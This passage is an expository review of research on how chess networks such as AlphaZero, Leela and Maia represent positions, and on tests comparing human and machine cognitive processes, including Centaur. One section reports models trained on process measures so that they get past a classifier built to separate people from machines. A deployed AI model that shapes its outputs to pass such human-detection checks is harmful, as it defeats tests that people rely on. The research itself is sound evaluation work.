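AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from imitating people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes for many such concepts at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of its training. Some, such as king safety, were parts of the formula an older version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. Another 116 were more specific, such as whether a player has both bishops.

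Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and a probe with that many weights could fit its training positions too closely. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They also trained two kinds of control probe, one on the raw board instead of the network's activity and one to predict random numbers. If a probe predicts a concept better from a layer than from the raw board, the network has done some of the computation for that concept.

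Many of the concepts passed this test. After 64,000 training steps, probes from the tenth layer onwards explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, with greater accuracy in later layers. The network therefore contains information about at least one future move.

Other concepts, such as the overall level of threats, were easiest to read in early layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses them as intermediate results. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which makes the bishop "bad", was not easy to read in any layer. This could be a real difference between AlphaZero and human masters, but the penalty may have hidden concepts that involve many pawns.

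In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such captures because its search will find them, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. They also explain that it is hard to test a concept by changing the board, because one change can affect two concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from an attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

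Probes for human concepts also can't find concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for such concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers looked for patterns in the network's activity without naming them in advance. They kept the patterns that another AI system could learn and that seemed new when compared with human games, then turned them into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters to study. A network can therefore pass every test for human concepts and still use concepts that the tests don't cover.

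### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used interventions to test whether Leela's policy network takes future moves into account. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network might choose the knight move because its layers contain information about the rook move, or because similar knight moves often work.

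The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve these. For each puzzle, they also made a slightly altered board, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's move but had little effect on the weaker version's.

They then ran the network on both boards and used activation patching, copying its activity at one square, in one layer, from the altered board's run into the original's. They measured the effect as a drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third half-move ends (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect from any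 other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37.

Activity at h4 therefore affects whether the network moves a knight to g6, although that move does not involve h4. Jenner and colleagues found one route by which information from h4 reaches g6. When an attention head in layer 12 updates the first half-move's destination square, it often gives a large weight to the third half-move's destination. They set that single weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 weights in the same head to zero had much less effect.

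They also identified 78 heads whose attention follows the way knights, bishops or rooks move. If the third half-move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the move's destination square. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the piece that moves third lowered the log odds by at least 1.5.

A probe predicted the destination of the third half-move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. This shows that the trained network contains information about the future move, and the interventions show that it uses what it stores on that square.

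These results apply to puzzles selected because they probably require look-ahead. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

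*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the seventh half-move. Probes read that move's destination only slightly better than they did from a random network, and patching it had a small effect, so seven half-moves is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 609 puzzles where the network gave two first moves similar probabilities, disturbing the squares of one move's line often made the other move more likely, which suggests that the network considers alternatives.

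Cruz's probes identified the destination squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had little effect, so it is uncertain whether the network uses this information. Cruz also acknowledges that these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

De Groot's players looked about as far ahead as the network, but that is weak evidence of a similar process. The players followed one line at a time, whereas the network's layers seem to process different moves in parallel. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced each of Leela's top two moves and found an average overlap of only 7 per cent. The overlap is low partly because the network is designed to calculate a move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

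### Correct solutions that disappear

Researchers can also see which move the network would choose if it stopped early, by feeding a middle layer's activity straight into the output stage. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) uses this method to find many of what it calls forgotten puzzles, where the solution is the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output.

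They used Jenner and colleagues' selection rules to collect 8,648 forgotten puzzles. To make sure the network could follow the solution, they required it to find White's later moves once the first had been played. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6 per cent of these puzzles.

A failure to look ahead does not explain the network's wrong answers. In the puzzles it got wrong, patching the third half-move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and so did removing the single attention weight in layer 12. In one mate-in-two puzzle, removing that weight lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Probes predicted the third half-move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved.

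Many of the forgotten solutions are sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 per cent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the solved ones. The share was 87.3 per cent among the 8,648 selected puzzles, but the selection rules favour sacrifices. In about two thirds of these selected puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates who is winning, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the one the network chose.

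Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers give too much weight to safety. To test this, they calculated a change in the network's activity that would make it less likely to choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and added it near the end of the network. This technique, called steering, recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, while random changes recovered far fewer.

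In the general set, steering raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, gaining 519 solutions and losing 129. The steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore solutions that a middle layer found and later layers dropped. Puzzles often have aggressive solutions, so a push towards aggression would help with many of them whether or not a middle layer had found the answer.

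The late layers usually improve the network's play. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1670. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits, so the training objective does not seem to cause the forgetting either. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a tendency to choose safe moves that works well elsewhere.

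An invented example shows how look-ahead can affect the output without determining it. Suppose the network adds up scores for two moves. Look-ahead adds 3 to the sacrifice and nothing to a quiet move, while a preference for safety subtracts 2 from the sacrifice and adds 2 to the quiet move. The sacrifice totals 1 and the quiet move totals 2, which gives the sacrifice a probability of about 27 per cent. Without look-ahead, that probability would be about 2 per cent, so look-ahead matters, but the network still chooses the quiet move.

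A person and a network can therefore both look ahead and still choose moves differently, so we also need to know how much weight each gives to what it finds. Researchers could ask players to think aloud while solving Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, then count how often someone mentions the winning sacrifice but plays a safer move. If players rarely did this, the network's failure would be less humanlike, even though caution is a familiar human trait.

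### Weak play without losing the concepts

Maia-2 is supposed to play worse at lower rating settings. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Dumb* whether these settings remove information about the position or only change how the network uses it.

Researchers selected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but, from some higher setting upward, always finds the best move. They then trained probes for 172 concepts. 128 of them concern control of a single square, such as whether a piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins and open files.

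Average probe accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly changed with the rating setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 per cent accurate at the lowest. Jiao and colleagues therefore suspected that the model still contains the relevant information at weak settings but doesn't use it.

They tested this with two interventions on 71 of the concepts. In the first, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activity into moves, and made a separate version for each concept. In the second, they left the network's weights unchanged and strengthened internal features associated with the concept. As a control for this steering, they strengthened random features. The table gives the percentage of test positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

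| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random steering | Concept steering | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

An output layer trained only at the highest setting still reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band. But the retrained layers did worse on average than the original on positions involving a different concept, except in the lowest band, so each had learned something specific to its concept rather than a generally stronger way of playing.

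### Comparison with weaker players

The memory experiments suggest instead that weaker players play worse because they know fewer patterns. If that is right, and Maia-2 retains the same patterns at its lowest setting as at its highest, then it matches weak players' moves while containing patterns those players don't know.

The probes and the memory experiments measure different things, which is a problem for this conclusion. The memory experiments test for chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces, while most of the 172 concepts in the probes are counts of attackers and defenders. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can work out these counts in any position, including a random one, so a weak player who knows few chunks could still do well at this.

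Maia-2's design also makes the steady probe accuracy less surprising. The first part of the network processes the board without using the rating, which only affects how two later blocks combine the results. Simple facts about the board could therefore easily pass through unchanged. Comparing these probes with ones trained on the raw board, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero, would show how much of the 96 per cent accuracy depends on the network's processing.

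The selection of positions also limits the conclusion. Maia-2 finds the best move in all of these positions at a higher setting with the same weights, so the network must contain what it needs to find that move. In positions where it fails at every setting, it may lack the relevant knowledge. The selection also keeps the starting figure of 14.4 per cent low, because the lowest setting always blunders in these positions.

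The rise to 82.8 per cent came from new output layers that Jiao and colleagues trained on the correct answers. For each concept, they used only positions in which the best move addressed the concept and the weak setting's move did not. A new layer could therefore learn to respond to threats where the old one had not. The result shows that the final activity contains enough information to choose the best move, but the original network may never have combined the information that way.

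Steering is better evidence on this point because it does not train a new output layer, and the random control rules out a general disturbance as the cause. But Jiao and colleagues chose to strengthen a concept they knew mattered in the position, as a chess teacher might point a student to a threatened knight.

People also fail to use what they know. A beginner who leaves a knight undefended can usually see this when asked. Even the experts in the Einstellung experiment missed a mate they were strong enough to find. For simple threats, Maia-2's low settings may therefore resemble weak players more than the comparison with memory suggests.

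Researchers could test whether Maia-2 blunders for the same reason people do by giving players with similar ratings the positions where it blunders. One group would choose a move, another would say which pieces have more attackers than defenders, and a third would choose a move after a hint about the important piece. If players answered the question well but blundered without the hint, their weakness would be similar to Maia-2's. If they couldn't answer the question, Maia-2 would be using information they don't have to imitate their moves.

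A recall test with a memory bottleneck would be more useful than probes for studying larger patterns. If Maia-2 recalled as many pieces at a rating setting of 1100 as at 2000, it would not show the difference in recall found between weak and strong human players.

The newer Maia-3 provides some evidence that a rating setting can also change which patterns influence a move. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), the experiment was to switch off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measure the change in a move's score. The average depth of the computation is then

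Σ ℓ · m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ,

where m_ℓ is the total change from switching off the heads in layer ℓ, one at a time. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average for knight moves that attack the king and queen together became 0.88 layers deeper. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating. The contributions of two later heads grew four to eight times, and at 2500 they accounted for 30 per cent of the total. Their attention partly follows the way knights move.

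Specialised patterns therefore have more influence at higher ratings, which is closer to how stronger human players differ from weaker ones. But switching off a head measures its effect on the move, so the network may still compute the same patterns at low rating settings and give them little weight. Litman also compares the shift with the greater planning depth of stronger players, but a network layer does not correspond to a half-move. The computation became deeper even for quiet moves and blunders, and it did not shift further for mates in three than for mates in one.

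### Brain scans and network layers

Researchers have also compared chess networks with players' brains. In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) scanned 20 experts and 13 novices while they looked at 40 positions and judged which of two consecutive boards was better. In the experts, activity towards the back of the brain varied mainly with how the boards looked, while activity further forward varied with their strategic content, such as whether they contained a checkmate.

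Costantino and colleagues joined a network that reads pictures of chessboards to one that plays chess. They measured how differently each layer responded to every pair of boards. In early layers, these differences mostly reflected how the pictures looked, while in later layers they reflected Stockfish's evaluations more strongly.

This shows that both systems go from appearance to strategy, but the study did not match particular layers with particular brain regions. The order is also built into the network, since its chess part can only start after its vision part has read the picture. Almost any system that turns a picture of a board into a move would show a similar progression, including one that uses heuristics unlike a human's. As with probes, reading a concept from brain activity does not show that the player uses it.

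Costantino and colleagues also compared errors on the 40 boards. The experts' errors resembled those of a strong version of Leela, while the novices' were more like those of a weaker network. But two systems that rarely make mistakes will have similar error records even if they never miss the same checkmate. Comparing players and networks with equal accuracy would show whether they fail on the same boards.

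## Test batteries and training to pass them

A humanlike result on any single process measure can have other explanations. A system may play badly on random boards because those boards are hard, or write long reasoning traces because its training rewarded length. Such explanations become less plausible when several unrelated measures agree, so researchers have begun to combine measures into test batteries.

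### The Process Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how people and machines carry out tasks. Its battery, the Process Turing Test, has 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, that cover memory, perception, decisions and planning. The experimenters kept data from 97 people and ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the battery 50 times each.

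In one task, the Iowa Gambling Task, participants draw ten times from four decks of cards. Decks C and D are less risky than A and B. In these two invented runs, the participants choose the safer decks equally often but in different ways.

| Draws | From C or D | Learning slope | Repeats of the previous deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A C C D C C D D | 7 of 10 | +0.6 | 3 of 9 |
| C D C B D C A D C B | 7 of 10 | −0.2 | 0 of 9 |

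The learning slope is the share of draws from safer decks in the second half of the run minus the share in the first half. The first participant apparently learned which decks were safer, while the second kept switching. Other measures include how often a participant stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the machines' performance did not differ reliably from people's. For each task, Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human runs from machine runs and scored it by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen human run as more human than a randomly chosen machine run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the 13 matched tasks, the average AUC was 0.88 with process measures and 0.55 with performance alone.

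The 0.55 is low partly because it covers only the tasks on which people and machines performed alike. On the other 17 tasks, performance alone gave 0.80 and process measures gave 0.87, a much smaller gap. The process classifier also usually had several numbers, while the performance classifier had one. Some of the process numbers are themselves measures of performance. In the Stroop task, for example, where participants name the ink colour of a word, the process measures include accuracy when the word matches the ink and accuracy when it conflicts.

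### Interface and instructions

The battery may also detect differences in how people and machines took the tests. People moved a mouse, while a model received a screenshot on each trial and returned an answer, such as a pair of coordinates, which separate software turned into a click. Measures such as the smoothness of the cursor's path or the timing of taps are therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

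The published instructions for people and models also differ. In one task, participants turn over tiles to find out which of two rows has the higher values. The instructions for people included a points penalty for each tile turned over, but the models' prompt left this out. A model that turned over more tiles than people may have had no reason to stop. In a memory task, people saw coloured squares flash and disappear, then had to click where one of them had been. The models apparently received the picture of the squares along with the question, so they had nothing to remember.

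Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with an obvious interest in showing that tests can separate people from machines. That is a reason to want an independent repetition with identical instructions, but not to dismiss the data. Their second experiment even shows how a machine can get past such a test.

### Training on process measures

For this experiment, Rmus and colleagues used three tasks that can be written as text: the gambling task, the tile task, and a card-sorting task with a hidden rule that changes without warning. They trained five open language models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Choice training taught a model to predict each choice a person made. Process training also pulled the model's process measures towards the human averages, by minimising

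L = L_choice + λ Σₖ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)².

L_choice is the penalty for predicting people's choices badly. For each process measure k, fₖ is the model's value, μₖ is the human average and σₖ is the standard deviation among people. The weight wₖ sets how much measure k counts, and λ sets how much the whole second term counts.

Suppose people repeat the previous deck on 40 per cent of draws, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that repeats it on 70 per cent is 1.5 standard deviations away, which adds 2.25 to the sum before weighting. If training brings the model down to 50 per cent, it adds only 0.25. The calculation uses the model's probabilities instead of its actual draws, so that training can make small adjustments in the right direction. If the model last drew from deck C and gives C a probability of 0.30 on the next draw, that counts as 0.30 of a repeat.

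Rmus and colleagues then gave the trained models' runs to a classifier that had learned to tell people from untrained models. The table shows the percentage of runs classed as human, averaged over the five model sizes. For the second column, they left some measures out of process training and used only those for the test. For the third, they tested each model on a different task from the one it was trained on. The last row is for Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices.

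| Model | Measures used in process training | Held-out measures, same task | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process training | 66 | 39 | 20 |
| Choice training | 42 | 34 | 17 |
| Centaur | 44 | 43 | – |

No untrained model exceeded 20 per cent. Process training therefore greatly improved scores on the measures it targeted but barely helped on another task.

The fall from 66 to 39 per cent somewhat overstates the effect of holding measures out. The figure for choice training also fell, from 42 to 34 per cent, even though choice training never targeted any process measure, so the held-out measures may be harder to pass. Process training's lead over choice training is a better comparison. It shrank from 24 percentage points to five on the held-out measures and to three on another task.

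Being classed as human is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier's training data included no runs from trained models. A run could therefore pass by being unlike those of the untrained models. The largest process-trained model passed 90.5 per cent of the time, although its measures were further from the human averages than those of the four smaller ones. A classifier that had learned from trained models' runs might detect it. The training formula also uses only averages, so a model could satisfy it by making every run typical, without reproducing the differences between people.

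Once developers train an AI on a process measure, that measure loses most of its value as evidence that the AI solves the task the way humans do. The chess model Allie was trained to predict people's thinking times, so a match between its predictions and those times shows only that the training worked. CHREST's match with human recall of randomised positions is better evidence, because its developers had fitted the program only to real positions.

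Even untargeted process measures are still behaviour, recorded in finer detail. Block's machine could store whole runs of the gambling task as easily as it stores conversations. The classifier could distinguish people from the three models, which shows that they differ in some way, but a failure to distinguish them would not have shown that they work the same way.

### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to imitate people across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) made it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama on 160 experiments written out as text, which include more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people.

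Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 per choice on participants whose data it had not been trained on, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and the specialised models about 57 per cent. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a specialised model.

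Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate its own choices and respond to their results. One of the experiments was the two-step task, in which a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one. On arrival, the player asks one of two aliens for treasure. The chance that each alien has treasure changes slowly.

Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the same ship again, while one who uses knowledge of the routes will take the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and others mix the two. Centaur's runs showed a similar range.

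Centaur also predicted people's choices better than the specialised model did in two modified tasks. One replaced the spaceships with flying carpets, and the other had three slot machines, whereas no slot-machine task in Centaur's training data had exactly three. Centaur also predicted people's responses in logical reasoning better than Llama did, although its training data included no logical reasoning tasks. These results are hard to explain as memorisation of particular experiments, though the flying-carpet task has the same structure as one in the training data.

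### Centaur's critics

Researchers disagree about what such predictions show. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, that the model lacks basic human limits, and that predicting behaviour does not explain it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition".

The missing limits are the easiest of these objections to check. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found superhuman memory and reaction times in Centaur. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that the model could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. The memory result is to be expected, since the model keeps the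 whole list in its input and training on people's choices does not create a bottleneck like that of human short-term memory.

In another criticism, Liu and Ding changed the context Centaur received in four tasks and concluded that it relied heavily on memorised patterns. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, an outside researcher says this shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider programme. Centaur still did best when it had the full context, and Liu and Ding did not address its success on new tasks.

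Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to put a number on the gap between behaviour and process. They describe an "ascription fallacy", which is to infer that a machine has human mechanisms because its performance matches people's. Their framework, LAPITHS, gives a system three scores between 0 and 1. On the two-step task, Centaur scored 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers, and 0.17 for using the mechanisms that theories of human learning propose. The last score counts for half of the total, so Centaur's overall plausibility is

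0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42.

When Da Pelo and colleagues varied the weights by 30 per cent, the total ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

The 0.17 depends on disputable judgements. Centaur gets no credit for calculating where each ship is likely to lead, because Da Pelo and colleagues infer from its design that it chooses in a single pass with no explicit representation of the routes. But Leela's policy network also chooses a chess move in a single pass, and interventions showed that it uses information about later moves. Only similar experiments on Centaur could show whether it represents the routes. The score for range is low because Centaur cannot see or move, which has little to do with how it solves a task presented as text.

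LAPITHS also compares Centaur with five general language models that had no training on human choices but could retrieve information about the task's rewards. Their average negative log-likelihoods were 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the original Llama's 0.63. If that comparison were fair, a model would not need special training on human behaviour to fit human choices about as well as Centaur does.

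A control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues undermines this result. When they removed the information about rewards on the current trial, the figures for two of the models rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing between two options (0.693). A player has to choose before learning the reward, so the models seem to have matched people's choices using information the people did not have. Da Pelo and colleagues also estimated each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's came directly from its output, so they treat the comparison as descriptive.

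Their objection about response times is stronger. People take longer over choices they are less sure of, and Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's choice probabilities explained much of the variation in human response times. But any model that reproduced people's choice probabilities would have the same uncertainty, however it worked. So the result isn't separate evidence that Centaur's process takes time in a humanlike way.

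### How its authors defend it

Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour a first step towards a theory of cognition. Pirolli notes that this is more modest than the claim in their 2024 draft. Binz and colleagues also respond to the charge that Centaur explains nothing by saying that researchers can use it to find explanations.

In their example, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In those cases, people had preferred the product with fewer positive ratings but a more reliable expert's support. A model that weighed both considerations together predicted choices as well as Centaur and was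 simple enough to understand.

Binz also suggests trying out experiments on Centaur before running them on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) goes further, developing theories from Centaur's simulated choices and then testing them on data from human experiments. Because the theories are tested on human data, Centaur doesn't have to work the way people do, as long as it behaves enough like them to suggest good theories.

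### Fairer comparisons

Researchers who study animals have long had to compare minds with very different senses and abilities. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend using these researchers' methods to study AI. They warn against concluding that a subject lacks an ability because it failed a test that suits it badly, and against crediting it with an ability when a simpler explanation could account for its behavior.

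Research on dogs provides an example of the first mistake. In early experiments, dogs often failed to find a reward that the experimenter had moved out of sight in a container, which suggested that they could not track hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and other tests indicated that they do have the ability. Similarly, language models do badly at some sums because they receive long numbers in awkward pieces, and they may have the same problem with chess positions written as text.

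The second mistake is the one people made with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Voudouris and colleagues compare Hans to image classifiers that seem humanlike until a change too small for people to notice makes them much less accurate.

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of experiments for comparing models with people, and reduces one source of unfairness in those comparisons. It converts each experiment into a standard description and uses that to generate both the web page for human participants and the prompt for models. This would have prevented the mismatch over the cost of tiles. The first release contains 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 papers, and Wu, Wang and colleagues used it to test 50 language models.

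Agreement was measured by R², the squared correlation between the average answers of people and those of a model. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92, so random variation among people explains little of the gap. Larger and newer models agreed with people more, but agreement improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding.

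CogGym measures only whether a model's outputs match people's, because Wu and colleagues left out response times. Comparing one half of the human group with the other, as CogGym does, would still be useful in chess, where nobody knows how accurately a model could predict moves in unfamiliar middle-game positions.

### The same parameters for people and models

Another method is to fit the same model of decision-making to the behaviour of humans and language models and compare the resulting settings. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a four-button game. One button lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is different. Some buttons are temporarily unavailable in each round, which shows whether a player who keeps pressing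 the same button is following the evidence or a habit.

The decision model has parameters for memory, for how strongly evidence guides choices, and for habits such as repeating the last press. For a forgetful player, evidence from round u has a weight of exp(−β(t − u)) in round t, where β is a memory parameter. If β is 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts about 37 per cent as much as new evidence. If β is zero, the player weighs all evidence equally. If β is negative, the player is stubborn and gives more weight to early evidence.

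People found the right button in about 61 per cent of games, and the best language models did about as well. An ideal player would succeed in 67.8 per cent. But people and models fell short for different reasons. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing uninformative buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. Models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points by pressing uninformative buttons and 2.9 by drawing the wrong conclusion.

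With extended reasoning, the models' settings for memory and use of evidence moved closer to people's. Centaur's settings remained far from people's. Its memory was poor, it made little use of evidence, and it chose the right button barely more often than chance. This is only one task, but it is a serious failure for a model meant to simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words.

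Differences between people and models are easier to interpret from shared parameters than from a classifier's output. But the parameters can only reveal differences that the decision model allows for, so two players with the same β might still store the evidence in quite different ways.

### A combined battery for chess

The battery in the table is a new, untried proposal for testing a chess system. It combines five kinds of evidence that researchers have mostly collected separately.

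| Test | Humanlike process predicts | Non-humanlike process predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random boards | Worse moves and longer thought, but very few illegal moves | Many illegal moves, or little decline beyond the added difficulty | A simple search program to measure difficulty |
| Removed squares | Hiding easily guessed pieces does little harm in real positions and more in scrambled ones | Equal harm in both | An "unknown" symbol that the network has learned to handle |
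| Thinking time | More time where thought improves the move, and extra time when a familiar pattern is reflected | Constant time, or time that depends only on the length of the solution | No training on human thinking times |
| Move distribution | The same range of moves as players of equal strength, including their common mistakes | The same favourite moves but different mistakes | The agreement between two halves of the human group |
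| Internal intervention | Disrupting a familiar group of pieces inside the network changes its moves as breaking up the group on the board changes people's | The moves depend mainly on features that do not matter to people | Random internal changes of the same size |

The random-board test measures how much more a system's play worsens than the difficulty of the boards would explain. Suppose the average loss of a search program that only counts pieces doubles from 40 centipawns per move on ordinary boards to 80 on random ones, while that of players with a given rating grows fivefold, from 30 to 150. A system whose loss rises from 20 to 100 declines as the players do, whereas a rise from 20 to 40 would match the program's decline. The system must be free to choose illegal moves, and people and machines need the same kind of board and enough time to use it.

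The removed squares should hold a mix of pieces that are easy to guess and pieces of similar importance that are hard to guess. The network has to learn what the "unknown" symbol means without any human data on hidden squares, or it may learn to copy the human pattern of errors.

Thinking time can mean seconds, tokens or positions searched, so experimenters should choose the unit before they see the results. They can learn little from the test about a policy network, because its single pass already sets it apart from people. For a language model, they could also vary the token limit, as Wang suggests for other problems.

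For the distribution of moves, the control is the divergence between two halves of a large group of players who have all faced the same unfamiliar positions. If the halves diverge by 0.03 on average, a system that diverges from them by 0.04 is nearly as close to the players as they are to one another, while a divergence of 0.20 would be a clear difference. Models trained on human moves, such as Maia-3, should be tested on Chess960 or other kinds of positions that were not in their training data.

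The intervention test is the hardest to match with human data, because nobody can switch off a single chunk in a player's memory. The closest substitute is to show players two boards with the same best move, one with a familiar group of pieces intact and the other with it broken up. Suppose players find the move less often on the second board. If the network relies on the group as they do, disrupting the network's representation of it on the first board should lower the move's probability. Experimenters should try several strengths of intervention.

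Before testing a new system, researchers should run the battery on cases where they know the answer. It should classify human players whose data they have set aside as humanlike, and Stockfish as not humanlike. If either result is wrong, the battery needs fixing. Researchers should also keep some of the positions and measures secret until after the test, so that developers cannot train on them.

Adding the five results into one score, as LAPITHS does, would be a mistake because a very good match on moves could hide a complete mismatch elsewhere. The combination of passes and failures is more informative. A system that reproduces players' moves in ordinary positions but breaks the rules on random boards has probably learned which moves are typical. One that slows down and performs worse where people do, but makes different mistakes, may share some human limits while judging positions differently.

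## Does a similar process mean similar failures?

A system that works through chess positions as people do might also go wrong where people do. That would matter to anyone who relies on the system, because familiar mistakes are easier to guard against. Failing alike can mean failing on the same items, giving the same wrong answers, or breaking under the same changes to the input.

A club player and a program can both throw away a win in the same rook endgame but play different wrong moves. The player might push a pawn while the program moves its king. Even if both push the pawn, they may respond differently to a change in the position. If an experimenter moves the enemy king one square to make the win easier to see, the player might find it while the program still pushes the pawn.

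An expert and a chess network could miss the same winning move for different reasons. In the Einstellung experiment, experts missed a short mate because they hardly looked for it. Leela's policy network sometimes favours a winning sacrifice in its middle layers but a different move in its final output.

### Error consistency

Two systems that are usually right will be right together on most items, even if they have nothing in common. Error consistency measures how far they err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Its usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

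κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means that both systems are right or both are wrong. Suppose a player and a program each solve 80 of 100 chess positions, with these results:

| | Player right | Player wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 70 | 10 |
| Program wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 positions, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It would be 0 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they always coincided. Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong moves the two chose, so it measures only the first kind of similarity.

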